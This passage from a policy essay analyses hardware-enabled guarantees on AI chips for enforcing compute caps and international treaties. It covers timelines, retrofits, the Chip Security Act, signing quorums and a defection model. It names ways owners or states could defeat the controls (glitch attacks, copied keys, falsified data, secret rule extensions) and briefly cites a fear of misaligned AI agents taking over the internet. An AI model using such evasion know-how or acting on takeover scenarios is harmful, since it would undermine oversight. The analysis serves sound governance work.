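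Barnett proposes slowing the rate at which a threshold goes out of date. Governments would ban training above the threshold and restrict research that makes it less effective, such as work on more efficient general-purpose training. Barnett thinks any pause longer than a few months would need some restrictions of this kind. Compliance would be difficult to verify, especially if AI systems could do the research.

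### Tighter rules for existing owners

To hold capability constant, approvers have to keep tightening the rules on chips that people have already bought. A company with 100,000 chips can train at full speed for almost twelve days before it reaches a cap of 10^26 FLOP. Three years later, at the 8-month rate, the tightened cap would allow a run of about twelve hours, and at a 10-fold yearly gain, it would allow less than seventeen minutes.

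The shorter run would still produce a model as capable as the longest permitted run did when the company bought the chips. The company could also use the chips for many small runs, or to serve customers. But its largest models would get no benefit from three years of better methods, and it may have bought a cluster of that size precisely to train them. Rivals with unregulated chips would pull ahead.

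If approvers instead wanted the threshold to follow the frontier, most of their updates would loosen the rules, and owners would gladly install them. Approvers need a way to force updates on unwilling owners only if they want to tighten the rules.

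## Whether the hardware can be built before the rules are agreed

The argument for building the hardware before governments agree on rules works only if, by the time they agree, enough chips contain the hardware and it can implement the rule they choose.

### How long it would take

Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding the guarantee processor and enclosure to all the leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that the new chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old ones. Together, that is 3.7 to 7.9 years from when the manufacturer begins active work.

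The design estimate is rough, because Nvidia doesn't publish its engineering timelines. Petrie and Aarne mention reports that a major architecture change takes three years from design to rollout. The displacement estimate is firmer, because it comes from Epoch AI's data on each chip generation's share of Nvidia's installed computing power. It measures the time from the launch of a new generation until the previous one is no longer useful for frontier development. The old chips still work at that point, but they make up too little of the total to matter at the frontier. They would matter for longer if computing power grew more slowly.

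If a manufacturer started in December 2026, all leading designs would have the feature between December 2027 and December 2030. Older chips would drop out of frontier development between about August 2030 and late 2034.

Engineers could build partly on existing hardware. Intel already puts an auxiliary processor, the Management Engine, in many of its main processors, and companies have sold secure enclosures for cryptographic processors for decades. In April 2025, four devices from IBM and Private Machines held the highest rating under FIPS 140, a certification scheme for such hardware. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, although an older IBM model had been broken. It is unclear how well they would resist an attack by a state. Engineers would also have to adapt the enclosures to the shape and high heat output of AI chips.

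### Retrofits, firmware and software

Petrie and Aarne also consider three quicker routes, all of which could work on chips that customers already own.

| Route | Works on chips already sold | Whose help it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device built into the chip or its circuit board | No | The chip's manufacturer | Takes years |
| Separate device added later | Yes | Sometimes only the maker of a replaceable part | Easier to detach or deceive |
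| New firmware | Yes | Whoever signs the firmware | Depends on the chip's existing physical security |
| Software on the server's main processor | Yes | Outside programmers can write it | The owner can run something else |

A retrofitted device could go into a spare slot. The trays in Nvidia's NVL72 racks have eight slots for drives, and some may be empty. Nvidia lets other companies' devices read a GPU's memory directly, so a plug-in guarantee processor might be able to take snapshots of a model during training. However, the data would first pass through several other components, where a sophisticated owner could falsify it. Nvidia's system for keeping customers' work confidential also blocked this kind of access in 2025, so Nvidia might have to change that system.

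The network card is a stronger candidate because data has to pass through it to reach other servers. Amazon already puts its own network cards in NVL72 systems, so a data centre can replace this part without waiting for a new GPU.

Firmware could be quicker still, because it could enforce a rule on future use without any new hardware. Nvidia reportedly puts 10 to 40 small general-purpose processors on each GPU, and some of them run a management system with access to the whole chip. New firmware could stop the chip unless its licence was regularly renewed, and a regulator could withhold renewal until auditors had seen evidence that the owner had followed the rules. But the firmware would still be vulnerable to the voltage-glitch attacks that work on unprotected chips, and outsiders would struggle to audit code on a proprietary chip.

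Software can produce signed records of how a developer trained a model, and the companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab were working on this in 2025. Petrie and Aarne think such records may be secure enough for domestic regulation, where a developer would struggle to hide a major effort to fake them. For an international agreement, they suggest using software while engineers develop hardware that rivals can trust more. Programmers could also write and test automatic checks in software before moving them to the guarantee processor.

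### The targets and late 2026

Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEGs to be ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the huge data centres that companies planned to build between 2025 and 2030.

The 2024 memo's earlier target of compelling prototypes by the end of 2025 seems to have been missed. A prototype existed by April 2025, but it only measured a chip's power use, and a year later Ansari still rated flexHEG as lacking a working prototype. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool can help locate chips, but it is monitoring software and contains no guarantee processor. A manufacturer that started in December 2026 could meet the 2027 target only if the work took the shortest time estimated. Retrofits and firmware have a better chance of meeting it, but their security is weaker.

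### How quickly new chips replace old ones

A simple model shows what share of the world's computing capacity would lack the feature at any time. If total capacity doubles every d months and every new chip carries the feature, then after t months the older chips hold a share of

2^(−t/d)

Epoch AI estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. The table compares that rate with a much slower one.

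| Time since every new chip began to carry the feature | Older chips' share if capacity doubles every 9 months | Older chips' share if capacity doubles every 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 40% | 71% |
| 2 years | 16% | 50% |
| 3 years | 6% | 35% |
| 4 years | 2.5% | 25% |

The faster column fits the displacement estimate well. The older chips would provide about 8 percent of capacity after 2.7 years and about 3 percent after 3.9 years.

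The model assumes that growth is steady and that owners keep all their old chips. If they scrapped some, the older share would fall faster. The model also uses Epoch AI's growth rate for quarterly sales as the growth rate of all chips in use, which is correct only if sales have grown at that rate for a long time. The least realistic assumption is that every new chip carries the feature. If makers outside the scheme supplied 10 percent of new capacity, 24 percent of all capacity would lack the feature after two years, and that share would never fall below 10 percent.

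After three years at the faster rate, the older chips are only 6 percent of the total, but they still provide as much computing power as the whole world had when the feature was introduced. If that was equal to ten million chips at 10^15 operations per second each, someone who gathered a tenth of them could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 28 hours. The falling share is the right measure for a rule that follows the moving frontier, because old chips can no longer compete there. The absolute amount matters more for a cap meant to keep everyone below a fixed level of capability, and it falls only when old chips wear out or their owners retrofit or scrap them.

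This supports the case for building early. At the nine-month rate, each year's delay leaves 2.5 times as much capacity without the feature.

But fast turnover also helps fixed limits, because the maker can put a new limit in each generation of chips. With steady growth, the average age of the world's computing capacity is d divided by the natural logarithm of 2, or about 13 months when d is nine. If the maker used antifuses to write an up-to-date limit into each batch, the average limit would also be 13 months old. It would be about 3 times too loose at the 8-month rate of algorithmic progress, and about 12 times too loose at 10-fold a year. With quarterly updates, the drift between updates would be 1.3-fold and 1.8-fold. Fixed limits renewed with each generation are therefore looser than limits updated quarterly, but far better than a limit that stays the same for every generation.

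However, the oldest chips would have much looser limits than the average. At the 8-month rate, the limit on a three-year-old chip would be 23 times too loose, and a developer who wanted to avoid the newer limits would look for these older chips.

Chip turnover may also slow down. Petrie and Aarne doubt that computing power can keep growing exponentially after 2030, because it would start to use a significant fraction of the world's electricity. An agreement that restricted the production of AI chips would also slow turnover. In either case, the chips in use at the time would stay important for many years, and so would any fixed limits in them. The ability to update the rules would then matter much more than it does now, while the industry replaces its chips so quickly.

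### What designers cannot leave until later

Because updates cannot add equipment, designers have to make some choices before anyone knows the rule. The table lists the main ones.

| Choice made at design | What later rules could use it for | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the chip's memory | Checking a model's structure, or taking snapshots for auditors | Checks have to rely on indirect evidence |
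| View of network traffic | Following a workload across many chips | Each chip can be judged only by itself |
| Control over the chip's data or operation | Blocking forbidden work | The device can only report |
| Reliable clock | Expiry dates and waiting periods | Time limits depend on rough substitutes |
| Secure storage | Keeping keys, version numbers and logs | Owners could steal keys or restore old rules |
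| Cryptography and random numbers | Checking updates, signing receipts and encrypting data | Outsiders cannot trust messages to or from the device |
| Keys of the first signers | Accepting the first update | Nobody can change the rules |

Choosing the right signals is hard because AI methods change. Designers in 2024 might have decided that network traffic was enough, since large training runs needed constant, heavy communication between chips. If developers then adopted Google DeepMind's low-bandwidth method of 2025, a processor monitoring only the network would have much less evidence. Petrie and Aarne recommend several independent sources of data, partly because an attacker would have to falsify all of them, but each additional source makes the device more complicated.

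Speed is another limit. Nvidia's ConnectX-8, a modern network card, can process up to 100 billion bytes per second, while the fast links on an H100 carry 900 billion. If used as a guarantee processor, the card could check traffic between servers, but it could not later be updated to inspect everything on the fast links as well. Storage is also a limit. The log that flexHEG chips use to count operations across a cluster takes about 30 bytes per chip, so a device with 3 megabytes free could keep a log for 100,000 chips but not for a million, unless it could safely store the rest elsewhere.

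The cryptography has to last as long as the chip. Petrie and Aarne would ideally like signatures that even a quantum computer could not forge. If somebody breaks a signature method in the chip's permanent memory, an attacker can sign new rules, and the chip cannot tell the approvers' repair from a forgery. Designers could reduce this risk by requiring two signatures based on different mathematics, but they would have to include that requirement in the original design.

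Somebody has to hold the first keys when the chips leave the factory, which may be years before governments agree on the approvers in a treaty. The first holder could later hand control to a group of states, as Dalrymple suggested, but buyers would have to trust that holder until then. Governments can therefore postpone choosing a compute cap much more easily than they can postpone choosing who may set one.

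### Seismic monitoring before the nuclear test ban

Scientists have developed verification technology long before a treaty at least once. In 1976, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts to study how countries could work together to detect underground nuclear explosions. The conference did not begin negotiating a complete test ban until 1994.

The group designed a global system in which seismic stations would send their measurements to shared data centres. It tested the system on a large scale in 1984 and 1991, and began a third test in 1995. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in September 1996. Its monitoring system drew heavily on the group's work and added detectors for underwater sound, very low-frequency sound in the air, and radioactive material.

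The precedent shows that governments will support technical work on verification before they agree on the rule. The same instruments were useful for different rules. A 1974 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and seismologists used their measurements to estimate whether tests had exceeded that limit. A complete ban lowered the limit to zero, but seismologists could still use the same instruments because earthquakes and explosions shook the ground in the same ways as before.

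AI training is a less stable target because developers keep changing their methods. The seismic system also can report a test but cannot stop it, and its few hundred stations cover the whole world, so nobody had to put a device in every potential weapon. The treaty has still not entered into force because several states that must ratify it have not done so, but the monitoring network operates anyway.

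The scientists did their research and trials before the treaty, and states built most of the permanent network after signing it. The seismic case is therefore good evidence for developing flexHEGs early, but it provides little evidence about whether to install them in every chip before an agreement.

### The price of the option

If the feature is built in advance, buyers pay more for every chip now so that governments can use the feature later if they want to. Petrie and Aarne guess that buyers would accept an extra cost of 1 to 2 percent, then 5 percent, then 20 percent as official support increases. The real cost could be higher or lower.

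The timing argument applies before governments have agreed on rules, so the relevant tolerance is 1 to 2 percent unless a government makes the hardware compulsory in advance. The interim report's figure of 3 percent for encrypting an H100's fast links would already exceed that, so designers would need dedicated circuits or a less ambitious device.

The option is worth buying if

p × s × V > c

Here p is the probability that governments agree on a rule that needs the feature while the chips are still useful, and s is the probability that the hardware then works despite attempts to defeat it. V is the benefit of already having the feature in those chips, and c is the extra cost.

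If p is 20 percent and s is 50 percent, the chance that the feature proves useful is 10 percent. Adding it to $100 billion worth of chips at a cost of 2 percent would take $2 billion, so the feature would need to be worth at least $20 billion if it proves useful. The next table varies both numbers. All the probabilities are illustrative, as nobody has measured them.

| Extra cost | Benefit needed if p × s is 5% | Benefit needed if p × s is 10% | Benefit needed if p × s is 25% |
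|---|---|---|---|
| 2% ($2 billion) | $40 billion | $20 billion | $8 billion |
| 5% ($5 billion) | $100 billion | $50 billion | $20 billion |
| 20% ($20 billion) | $400 billion | $200 billion | $80 billion |

If the feature prevented a catastrophe, the benefit could be far larger than any figure in the table. But a simple fixed limit might have prevented it too. If a nearly free fixed limit would be enough in half of the cases, the updatable device adds value only in the other half, and the benefit in each of those must be twice as large to justify the cost. However, p may be higher if the hardware exists, since governments could be more willing to agree on a rule they can already verify. Protecting owners' data might also offset part of the device's cost.

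Fast turnover weakens the case for adding the feature early, because most of the coverage would come from chips sold shortly before an agreement. If every new chip carries the feature for three years, governments agree at the end of the third, and total computing capacity doubles every nine months, then chips from the third year hold about 60 percent of all capacity, those from the second year 24 percent, and those from the first year less than 10 percent.

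It therefore makes sense to separate the cost of developing the feature from the cost of installing it. The table shows how much capacity would lack the feature after an agreement, depending on how far the work had gone by then. It assumes that design takes two years and that factories can use a finished design at once.

| Progress when governments agree | At once | One year later | Two years later | Three years later |
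|---|---|---|---|---|
| No design | 100% | 100% | 100% | 40% |
| Finished design, but no chips have it | 100% | 40% | 16% | 6% |
| Every new chip has had it for two years | 16% | 6% | 2.5% | 1% |

A finished design saves two years of waiting. The $30 million research programme in the Institute for Progress essay is worth funding even if an agreement is quite unlikely. Installing the feature everywhere costs far more. A 2 percent overhead on $100 billion worth of chips is $2 billion, more than 60 times the cost of the research. That is worth paying only if an agreement seems fairly likely within a few years, or if growth in computing power is about to slow and leave a generation of chips in use for a long time.

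### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress is considering a bill that would require some chip security before anyone has settled the details. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to combat AI chip smuggling. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*.

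Huizenga offered a revised version in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026). The amendment would require exported AI chips for data centres to have a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether somebody has illegally diverted them. The mechanism could be a regular inspection, a statement from a trusted company that it can account for all its chips, a location ping, or another method that the Commerce Department finds convincing.

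| Step in the June text | Deadline after enactment | Date if the Act became law on 31 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce recommends mechanisms to Congress | 210 days | July 2027 |
| Commerce proposes regulations | 270 days | September 2027 |
| Exported chips must have a mechanism | 1 year | December 2027 |
| Commerce reports on possible improvements | 2 years, then annually for 3 years | December 2028 |
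| Commerce may require the improvements | Within 2 years of completing an assessment | December 2030, after the first one |

Commerce would have wide discretion. It could choose different mechanisms for different regions and companies, and decide whether to keep a record of each chip's location and user. It could also waive the requirements, after giving Congress 30 days' notice, if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and other conditions were met. On paper, this resembles an updatable rule because officials could change the required mechanism without a new law.

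The text does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, a mechanism that restricts where a chip works, or location checks that need physical changes to the chip. The initial mechanisms must use techniques that are feasible on the day the Act becomes law, which favours software and firmware over anything like a flexHEG. Chips inside the United States are exempt, and the requirement applies to a chip when somebody exports it or transfers it abroad. Chips that stay with their present owners would therefore not be covered, so the installed base would come under the scheme only gradually.

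The deadlines have grown longer since 2025. According to Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, the first mechanisms were originally due after 180 days, and improvements might now take about four years. The original *Chip Security Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) gave Commerce one year to assess additional mechanisms, and the June version gives it two. The requirements have also become weaker in places. Under the March text that Rehman quotes, the final rule had to make companies report failed checks, but under Huizenga's June text it "may" do so. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, also wants the record of chips to be compulsory because it could help to verify a later treaty. Such a record would be useful under almost any rule, and Commerce could start it without new hardware.

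The industry disagrees about whether even these measures are practical. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsored the Act, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said they could implement the requirements. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays the interview, notes that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests to confirm this.

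In November, the Act was one of three chip security bills being considered for the Senate's defence bill. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signalled support for a group of chip export measures (*Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, Political Wire, 2026). His was the last approval needed to attach three export-control bills to the defence package, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress was expected to release the package within days, and the final text may differ from the June version.

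Foster plans to go further in the new year with a bill that would require a licence to operate advanced GPUs. The licence would have to be verified before a chip could connect. Petrie and Aarne's firmware licence could do something similar on existing chips if the manufacturer signed the code, though it would be much easier to defeat than a guarantee processor in a secure enclosure.

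## Whether chips already installed could enforce a later treaty

If Congress passes the Chip Security Act, exporters will add security mechanisms to AI chips to catch smugglers. Petrie and colleagues hope that hardware adopted for ordinary reasons like this could one day help enforce an international agreement. Governments would not have to wait for new chips, but each would have to trust chips a rival made before the agreement existed.

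### From commercial security to a treaty

Petrie and colleagues envisage a path that starts with commercial security. This stage had begun by 2025. Some GPUs offered confidential computing, which encrypts a customer's work so that even the data centre's operator cannot read it. Companies were building on its attestation features so that customers could check, for example, that nobody had planted a back door in a model adapted for them.

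In the second stage, governments make such features a condition of export. Buyers in countries that the US government only partly trusts would accept them to get chips they could not otherwise get. Petrie and colleagues had in mind the AI Diffusion Framework, a US export rule of January 2025 that would have required approved data centres in a middle tier of countries to protect the weights of frontier models even from employees with physical access. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. The Chip Security Act could replace it in this stage, although the Act's first mechanisms only have to detect diverted chips.

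In the third stage, governments would agree to the treaty, perhaps prompted by an incident. They would start with the leading developers' data centres and then add others, so that no developer could run a secret project elsewhere. Petrie and colleagues concede that nobody could fully trust this system, because no international inspectors would have watched the factories that made the chips. They think governments might still rely on it temporarily if they had nothing better.

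The step from the second stage to the third is the hardest because a treaty has to withstand the governments that signed it, whereas an export condition has to stop smugglers and dishonest employees. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), the volume on international security, points out that a government can use hardware controls on its own exports without convincing other countries that the controls are trustworthy. A rival might therefore have the most reason to suspect the chips from the second stage.

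### What an update can hand over

Suppose an American company sells a million flexHEG chips that accept any rule signed by the US government. Some years later, the United States, China and the European Union agree on a cap of 10^26 FLOP. The US government signs one last update by itself, which installs the cap and replaces the list of signers with three approvers, all of whom must sign every later update. Dalrymple calls this "a quorum to change the quorum". From then on, the chips should reject a rule that only the US government has signed.

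Chinese experts could read the update and confirm what its code does, but they could not tell from the code whether the hardware follows it, or whether the chip also contains a second, undisclosed key that still gives Washington control.

| Question about an installed chip | Can an update settle it? | What else could help |
|---|---|---|
| Which rule does it enforce? | Yes | Attestation of the installed version |
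| Who must sign the next update? | Yes, if the present signers agree | Attestation of the list of signers |
| Who made it? | No | Factory records and a registry |
| Does the hardware match its design? | No | Taking sample chips apart |
| Did anyone copy its private key? | No | New keys issued in front of inspectors |
| Has the owner tampered with it? | No | Physical inspection |

A copied key is especially hard to rule out. If the factory wrote the chip's private key into its memory, somebody there could have kept a copy without leaving a trace on the chip. Anyone with the copy could forge the chip's receipts. Inspectors could visit the data centre and have each chip generate a new key, but they would then depend on the chip's random number generator, which the same factory made.

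### Checking chips made before the agreement

The first remedy is a design review. The maker's government would share the design documents and source code, and experts from the other side would go through each decision with the designers and investigate any that the designers could not justify.

Aarne and Petrie expect commercial designs to do badly in such a review. Chip companies hurry to release products and design for attackers weaker than a hostile state, and their customers can rarely judge how secure a chip is. Even an openly published design can contain a hidden weakness. People have long suspected the US National Security Agency of weakening two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG, for its own use. Physical defences may be harder to review than code, because engineers have no comparable way to prove them correct.

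A review of documents also says nothing about what the factory built. Inspectors could check this by choosing installed chips at random, taking them apart and comparing their circuits with the design. For newly made devices, Aarne and Petrie suggest testing perhaps one in 1,000, with the most expensive imaging for only some of these. If inspectors test a fraction p of all chips and n chips are compromised, the chance that the sample includes at least one compromised chip is

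1 − (1 − p)^n

The table applies this to a sample of one in 1,000. The last column assumes that each chip performs 10^15 operations per second.

| Compromised chips | Chance that the sample includes one | Time these chips would need to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 3,200 years |
| 100 | 10% | 32 years |
| 1,000 | 63% | 3.2 years |
| 10,000 | more than 99.9% | less than 4 months |

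Sampling therefore protects well against a secret training run but poorly against theft, since a single compromised device may be enough to extract a powerful model's weights. Inspectors also have to recognise the flaw when they see it. Checking more chips doesn't help if the flaw is in the design, because every chip has it, and taking chips apart won't reveal that somebody has copied the keys without altering the hardware.

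Inspectors can do much more for chips that have not yet been made. Under Aarne and Petrie's plan, each bloc would keep a representative in the factory. Manufacturing machines could block production of a different design unless an international official permitted it. Chips from each production line would go to randomly chosen test centres, and customers would receive random assortments, so that nobody could arrange to buy up a compromised batch.

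None of this can be done to a chip that is already in a data centre. But the agreement may have to rely on installed chips for only a short time. If every new chip came from a supervised factory and capacity kept growing at the recent rate, the chips already installed would provide only 16 percent of total capacity two years later.

During those years, inspectors would have to make sure that nobody moved or opened the chips. They would visit a random selection of the chips, data centres and factories in the international registry. Aarne and Petrie would also register some manufacturing equipment. An attacker might cut the power before tampering with a device, so each device could log when it was switched off, and its owner would have to explain why. Owners would send broken devices to a trusted facility for destruction.

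A government could still claim to have lost chips that it had sent to a secret data centre. Aarne and Petrie call this the missing chips problem. If the chips need their licences renewed regularly, the other parties can refuse to renew the licences of missing chips. They think a system could do without a registry only if its enclosures were perfect, its rules caught every violation, and chips outside the system posed no threat. Aarne and Petrie consider it very unlikely that all these conditions would hold when governments first come to depend on the system.

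### Parts from rival blocs

Governments that do not trust each other's designs could combine them. In one arrangement, each of two blocs builds a guarantee processor to the same specification, and all data passes through both. If the outputs differ, the device locks. A back door in one processor would be useless unless the other had it too. The mechanism that compares the outputs also needs protection, so each bloc could build an enclosure, with one inside the other. Countries outside both blocs could trust the device as long as they believed the two would not collude.

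Aarne and Petrie think doubling the parts might raise the extra cost from 5 to 10 percent of the chip's price. The arrangement would also let either bloc build in a way to disable the other's chips, because a processor designed to give a wrong answer would lock the device.

Each bloc could instead make the enclosures for the chips the other uses, which would give it good reason to make them strong. Aarne and Petrie do not recommend this for guarantee processors, because a hidden flaw in the licensing code could let the maker restrict its rival's chips.

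It would be difficult to add a rival's parts to chips that are already installed. The most likely place for them is the network card, which can be replaced. A Chinese card could check the traffic leaving an American server, and an American card could do the same for a Chinese server.

### Chips outside the system

Most AI chips may lack the feature when an agreement begins. Aarne and Petrie would start with a census based on chipmakers' and governments' records, then recall some chips for retrofitting. They expect good coverage because a fairly small number of large companies own most data-centre chips. They would register even modest chips, since registration is cheap and governments might later find them more dangerous than expected. They would probably exempt consumer graphics cards but watch for bulk purchases.

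A census could not rule out secret government data centres, because governments can press companies to falsify their records. It is meant only to make the amount of unrecorded computing power about as small as the amount from other marginal sources.

States with their own chip factories are a more lasting problem. A state that wanted to leave an enforced agreement could not rewrite the rules on its installed chips, but it could start making ordinary ones. This would take time, and the other parties could respond as the new chips accumulated. Aarne and Petrie suggest that states might divide up the supply chain so that none of them could make advanced chips alone. They note that no state now has a complete domestic supply chain for frontier chips. But a state that gave up the chance to build one would become more dependent on its rivals, which many governments are trying to avoid.

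### Who signs

If every approver has to sign a new rule, no group of states can impose one on another. But a new restriction can then be only as strict as the least worried approver will accept. For example, if five approvers negotiating the first cap on training each name the lowest figure they would agree to, the cap can be no lower than the highest of those figures.

| Approver | Lowest cap it would accept |
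|---|---|
| A | 10^25 FLOP |
| B | 10^25 FLOP |
| C | 3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| D | 10^26 FLOP |
| E | 10^27 FLOP |

If all five approvers must sign, the strictest possible cap is 10^27 FLOP. If four are enough, it is 10^26, and if three are enough, it is 3 × 10^25. Adding approvers slows negotiations and makes it more likely that one will be very tolerant of risk. Smaller states could share a single seat, which would give them a say without adding many vetoes. But once a strict rule is in force, requiring unanimity lets the most cautious approver refuse to loosen it.

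The alternative is a supermajority vote in which some states have more votes than others. Aarne and Petrie mention that even large multinational companies might be able to negotiate a vote for themselves. If a rule needs k of n votes to pass, a state can block it alone only if it has at least n − k + 1 votes. For example, it would need 34 votes if a rule needed 67 of 100 to pass. States with fewer votes could face a rule aimed at them, such as one that slowed a type of chip or model used mainly by them, or one that pressured them to share their technology.

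Major states would therefore probably insist on a veto. They might accept a supermajority if they were unsure whether they would be its target or would need it to restrain another state. A veto would also appeal to states that are behind in AI, because they could use it to make the leader slow down or share its models. That would give the leader a reason to refuse them one.

States could let specialists set some of the numbers. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an expert panel regularly revise compute thresholds. The panel would give models a broad set of capability tests and adjust the threshold when a model reached a known score with less compute than before. Approvers could agree in advance to sign the panel's figure if it fell within a certain range, but the chips could not force them to keep that promise.

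### Expiry and extensions

Expiry dates make a veto much more powerful, because any approver could shut down every chip in the system by refusing to sign the next rule. An approver that had secretly broken the protection on its own chips could use this power to disable everybody else's.

The remedy in the basic flexHEG arrangement is to let some of the approvers extend the current rule. But after all five approvers agree to lower the cap, a few of them could secretly sign an extension of the old rule for their own data centres, and the chips there could not detect that a stricter rule exists. If an extension needs e of n signatures, then e approvers can avoid a stricter rule in this way, and n − e + 1 approvers can cause a shutdown by refusing to sign.

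| Signatures needed for an extension (of 5) | Approvers who can secretly keep the old rule | Approvers who can shut down the chips by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

The last two numbers always add up to n + 1, so no choice of e protects against both dangers. Attestation would help because chips could prove they ran the new rule, but a state could say it had lost the chips that couldn't prove this. Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each approver's signing key inside a flexHEG device that numbers everything it signs and will not sign two conflicting rules. They leave the details to further research.

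Some people might want every major state to be able to stop AI development, since they all share the risk. Aarne and Petrie think this would be most feasible if research chips could be separated from the chips that run finished models in important services. A deadlock would then halt research but not those services.

### Whether a state would gain by defecting

Critics of AI agreements argue that states would break them to get ahead. Aarne and Petrie examine this with a simple model of two rival states or blocs that have already joined an agreement. It has four quantities:

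- **U(C)** is the value to a state of continued cooperation, which they set at 1.
- **U(W)** is the value of winning an AI race without a catastrophe, measured against U(C).
- **P(doom)** is the probability that an uncontrolled race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, such as a major war or the loss of control over AI.
- **P(W|D)** is the probability that a state wins the race if it is the first to defect.

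Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe both have a value of 0. The first state to defect gets U(W) only if there is no catastrophe and it wins. Cooperation therefore holds when

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1

In the main example, winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 0.1. The left side is then 1.5 × 0.9 × P(W|D), or 1.35 × P(W|D), which is less than 1 if P(W|D) is below 0.74. A state would therefore gain by defecting only if its odds of winning were at least almost three to one.

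The value of 1.5 for U(W) is a compromise. A state that valued every gain in territory and resources equally might put it between 2 and 10, while one that wanted only to keep its present position would put it near 1. The estimate of P(doom) is based on a 2023 survey in which the median machine-learning researcher saw at least a 5 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. That figure is doubled because the survey did not assume an uncoordinated race and probably left out lesser catastrophes.

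The result depends heavily on both guesses. The table gives the value that P(W|D) has to stay below.

| Value of winning, U(W) | P(doom) = 5% | P(doom) = 10% | P(doom) = 30% | P(doom) = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.88 | 0.93 | Always stable | Always stable |
| 1.5 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.95 | Always stable |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.71 | Always stable |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.83 |

"Always stable" means that a state would not defect even if it were certain to win. To find where this begins, set P(W|D) to 1. The condition becomes U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) < 1, which gives

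P(doom) > 1 − 1/U(W)

Aarne and Petrie mistakenly print the threshold as P(doom) > 1/U(W). If U(W) is 3 and P(doom) is 0.4, their formula implies that cooperation is stable whatever the odds of winning, but a side certain to win would do better by defecting, with an expected payoff of 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. If U(W) is 1.5, their threshold is too high, at 67 percent instead of 33 percent. The two formulas agree only when U(W) is 2. The error does not affect the result of 0.74.

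Even when the condition holds, suspicion can destroy an agreement. In the main example with P(W|D) at 0.7, cooperation is worth 1, defecting first is worth 0.945, and being left behind is worth 0.405. A state that trusts its rival should cooperate, but if it thinks there is more than about a 9 percent chance that the rival will defect first, it does better to defect immediately. Good verification therefore has to both catch cheats and reassure honest states that nobody is about to cheat.

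A state that is ahead has less reason to join. If it has an 80 percent chance of winning outside the agreement, racing is worth 1.08 in the main example. It would join only if the other side offered concessions that made the agreement worth more than that, or if it believed that P(doom) was above about 17 percent.

The model's most doubtful assumption is that a state would find defeat by a rival as bad as extinction. If losing were worth 0.5 instead of 0, the limit on P(W|D) in the main example would fall from 0.74 to 0.61. The model also treats defection as all or nothing, whereas real governments would have to judge what a refused inspection or a few missing chips meant. If inspectors found one secret data centre, the other side would wonder how many more there were, and the offender might have to accept much more intrusive inspections to regain its trust.

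### Why reporting may be more stable than enforcement

An agreement based on verification-only chips is easier to break, because the chips don't block anything, but Aarne and Petrie think it would probably be more stable. If one side stops complying or stops supplying receipts, the other can immediately abandon the limits on its own chips. The first side to defect therefore gains little, and P(W|D) stays near 0.5, which makes defection worth about 0.68 in the main example.

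Under enforced rules, a state has to find a way around the device before it can defect. If it succeeds in secret, the rules still restrict its rival's chips, and the rival may need a long time to remove those restrictions. If the successful state is also an approver, it can refuse to sign an update that would lift them. If this raised P(W|D) to 0.9, defection would be worth about 1.2. The danger is greatest if the flaw is in software, because a state could then exploit it on a huge number of chips at once, while physical tampering would be slower.

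An agreement could let its rules lapse on expiry, as binding commitments do, which would free the other side within one update lifetime. But any approver could then end the rules by refusing to renew them.

The comparison leaves out some advantages of enforcement. Enforcement also binds terrorists and smugglers, who are not players in the model. A reporting agreement, if it collapsed, would leave both sides with large numbers of unrestricted chips ready for the most dangerous kinds of training. Aarne and Petrie observe that this prospect might deter defection by raising P(doom), though it would also make any collapse worse.

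They describe one case in which enforcement would be more stable, where a state might do decisive damage within hours of breaking the rules, before anyone could respond. They did not find this particularly plausible in April 2025, but it is harder to dismiss now. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over the entire internet. He was writing about an accident, but a government might attempt something similar on purpose.

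### International proposals in late 2026

Interest in slowing AI development grew quickly in 2026. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI research. The statement does not mention chips or take a position on reporting versus enforcement. Its signatories believe that the world does not yet have the tools, and the case for starting work on flexHEGs early is based on the same premise.

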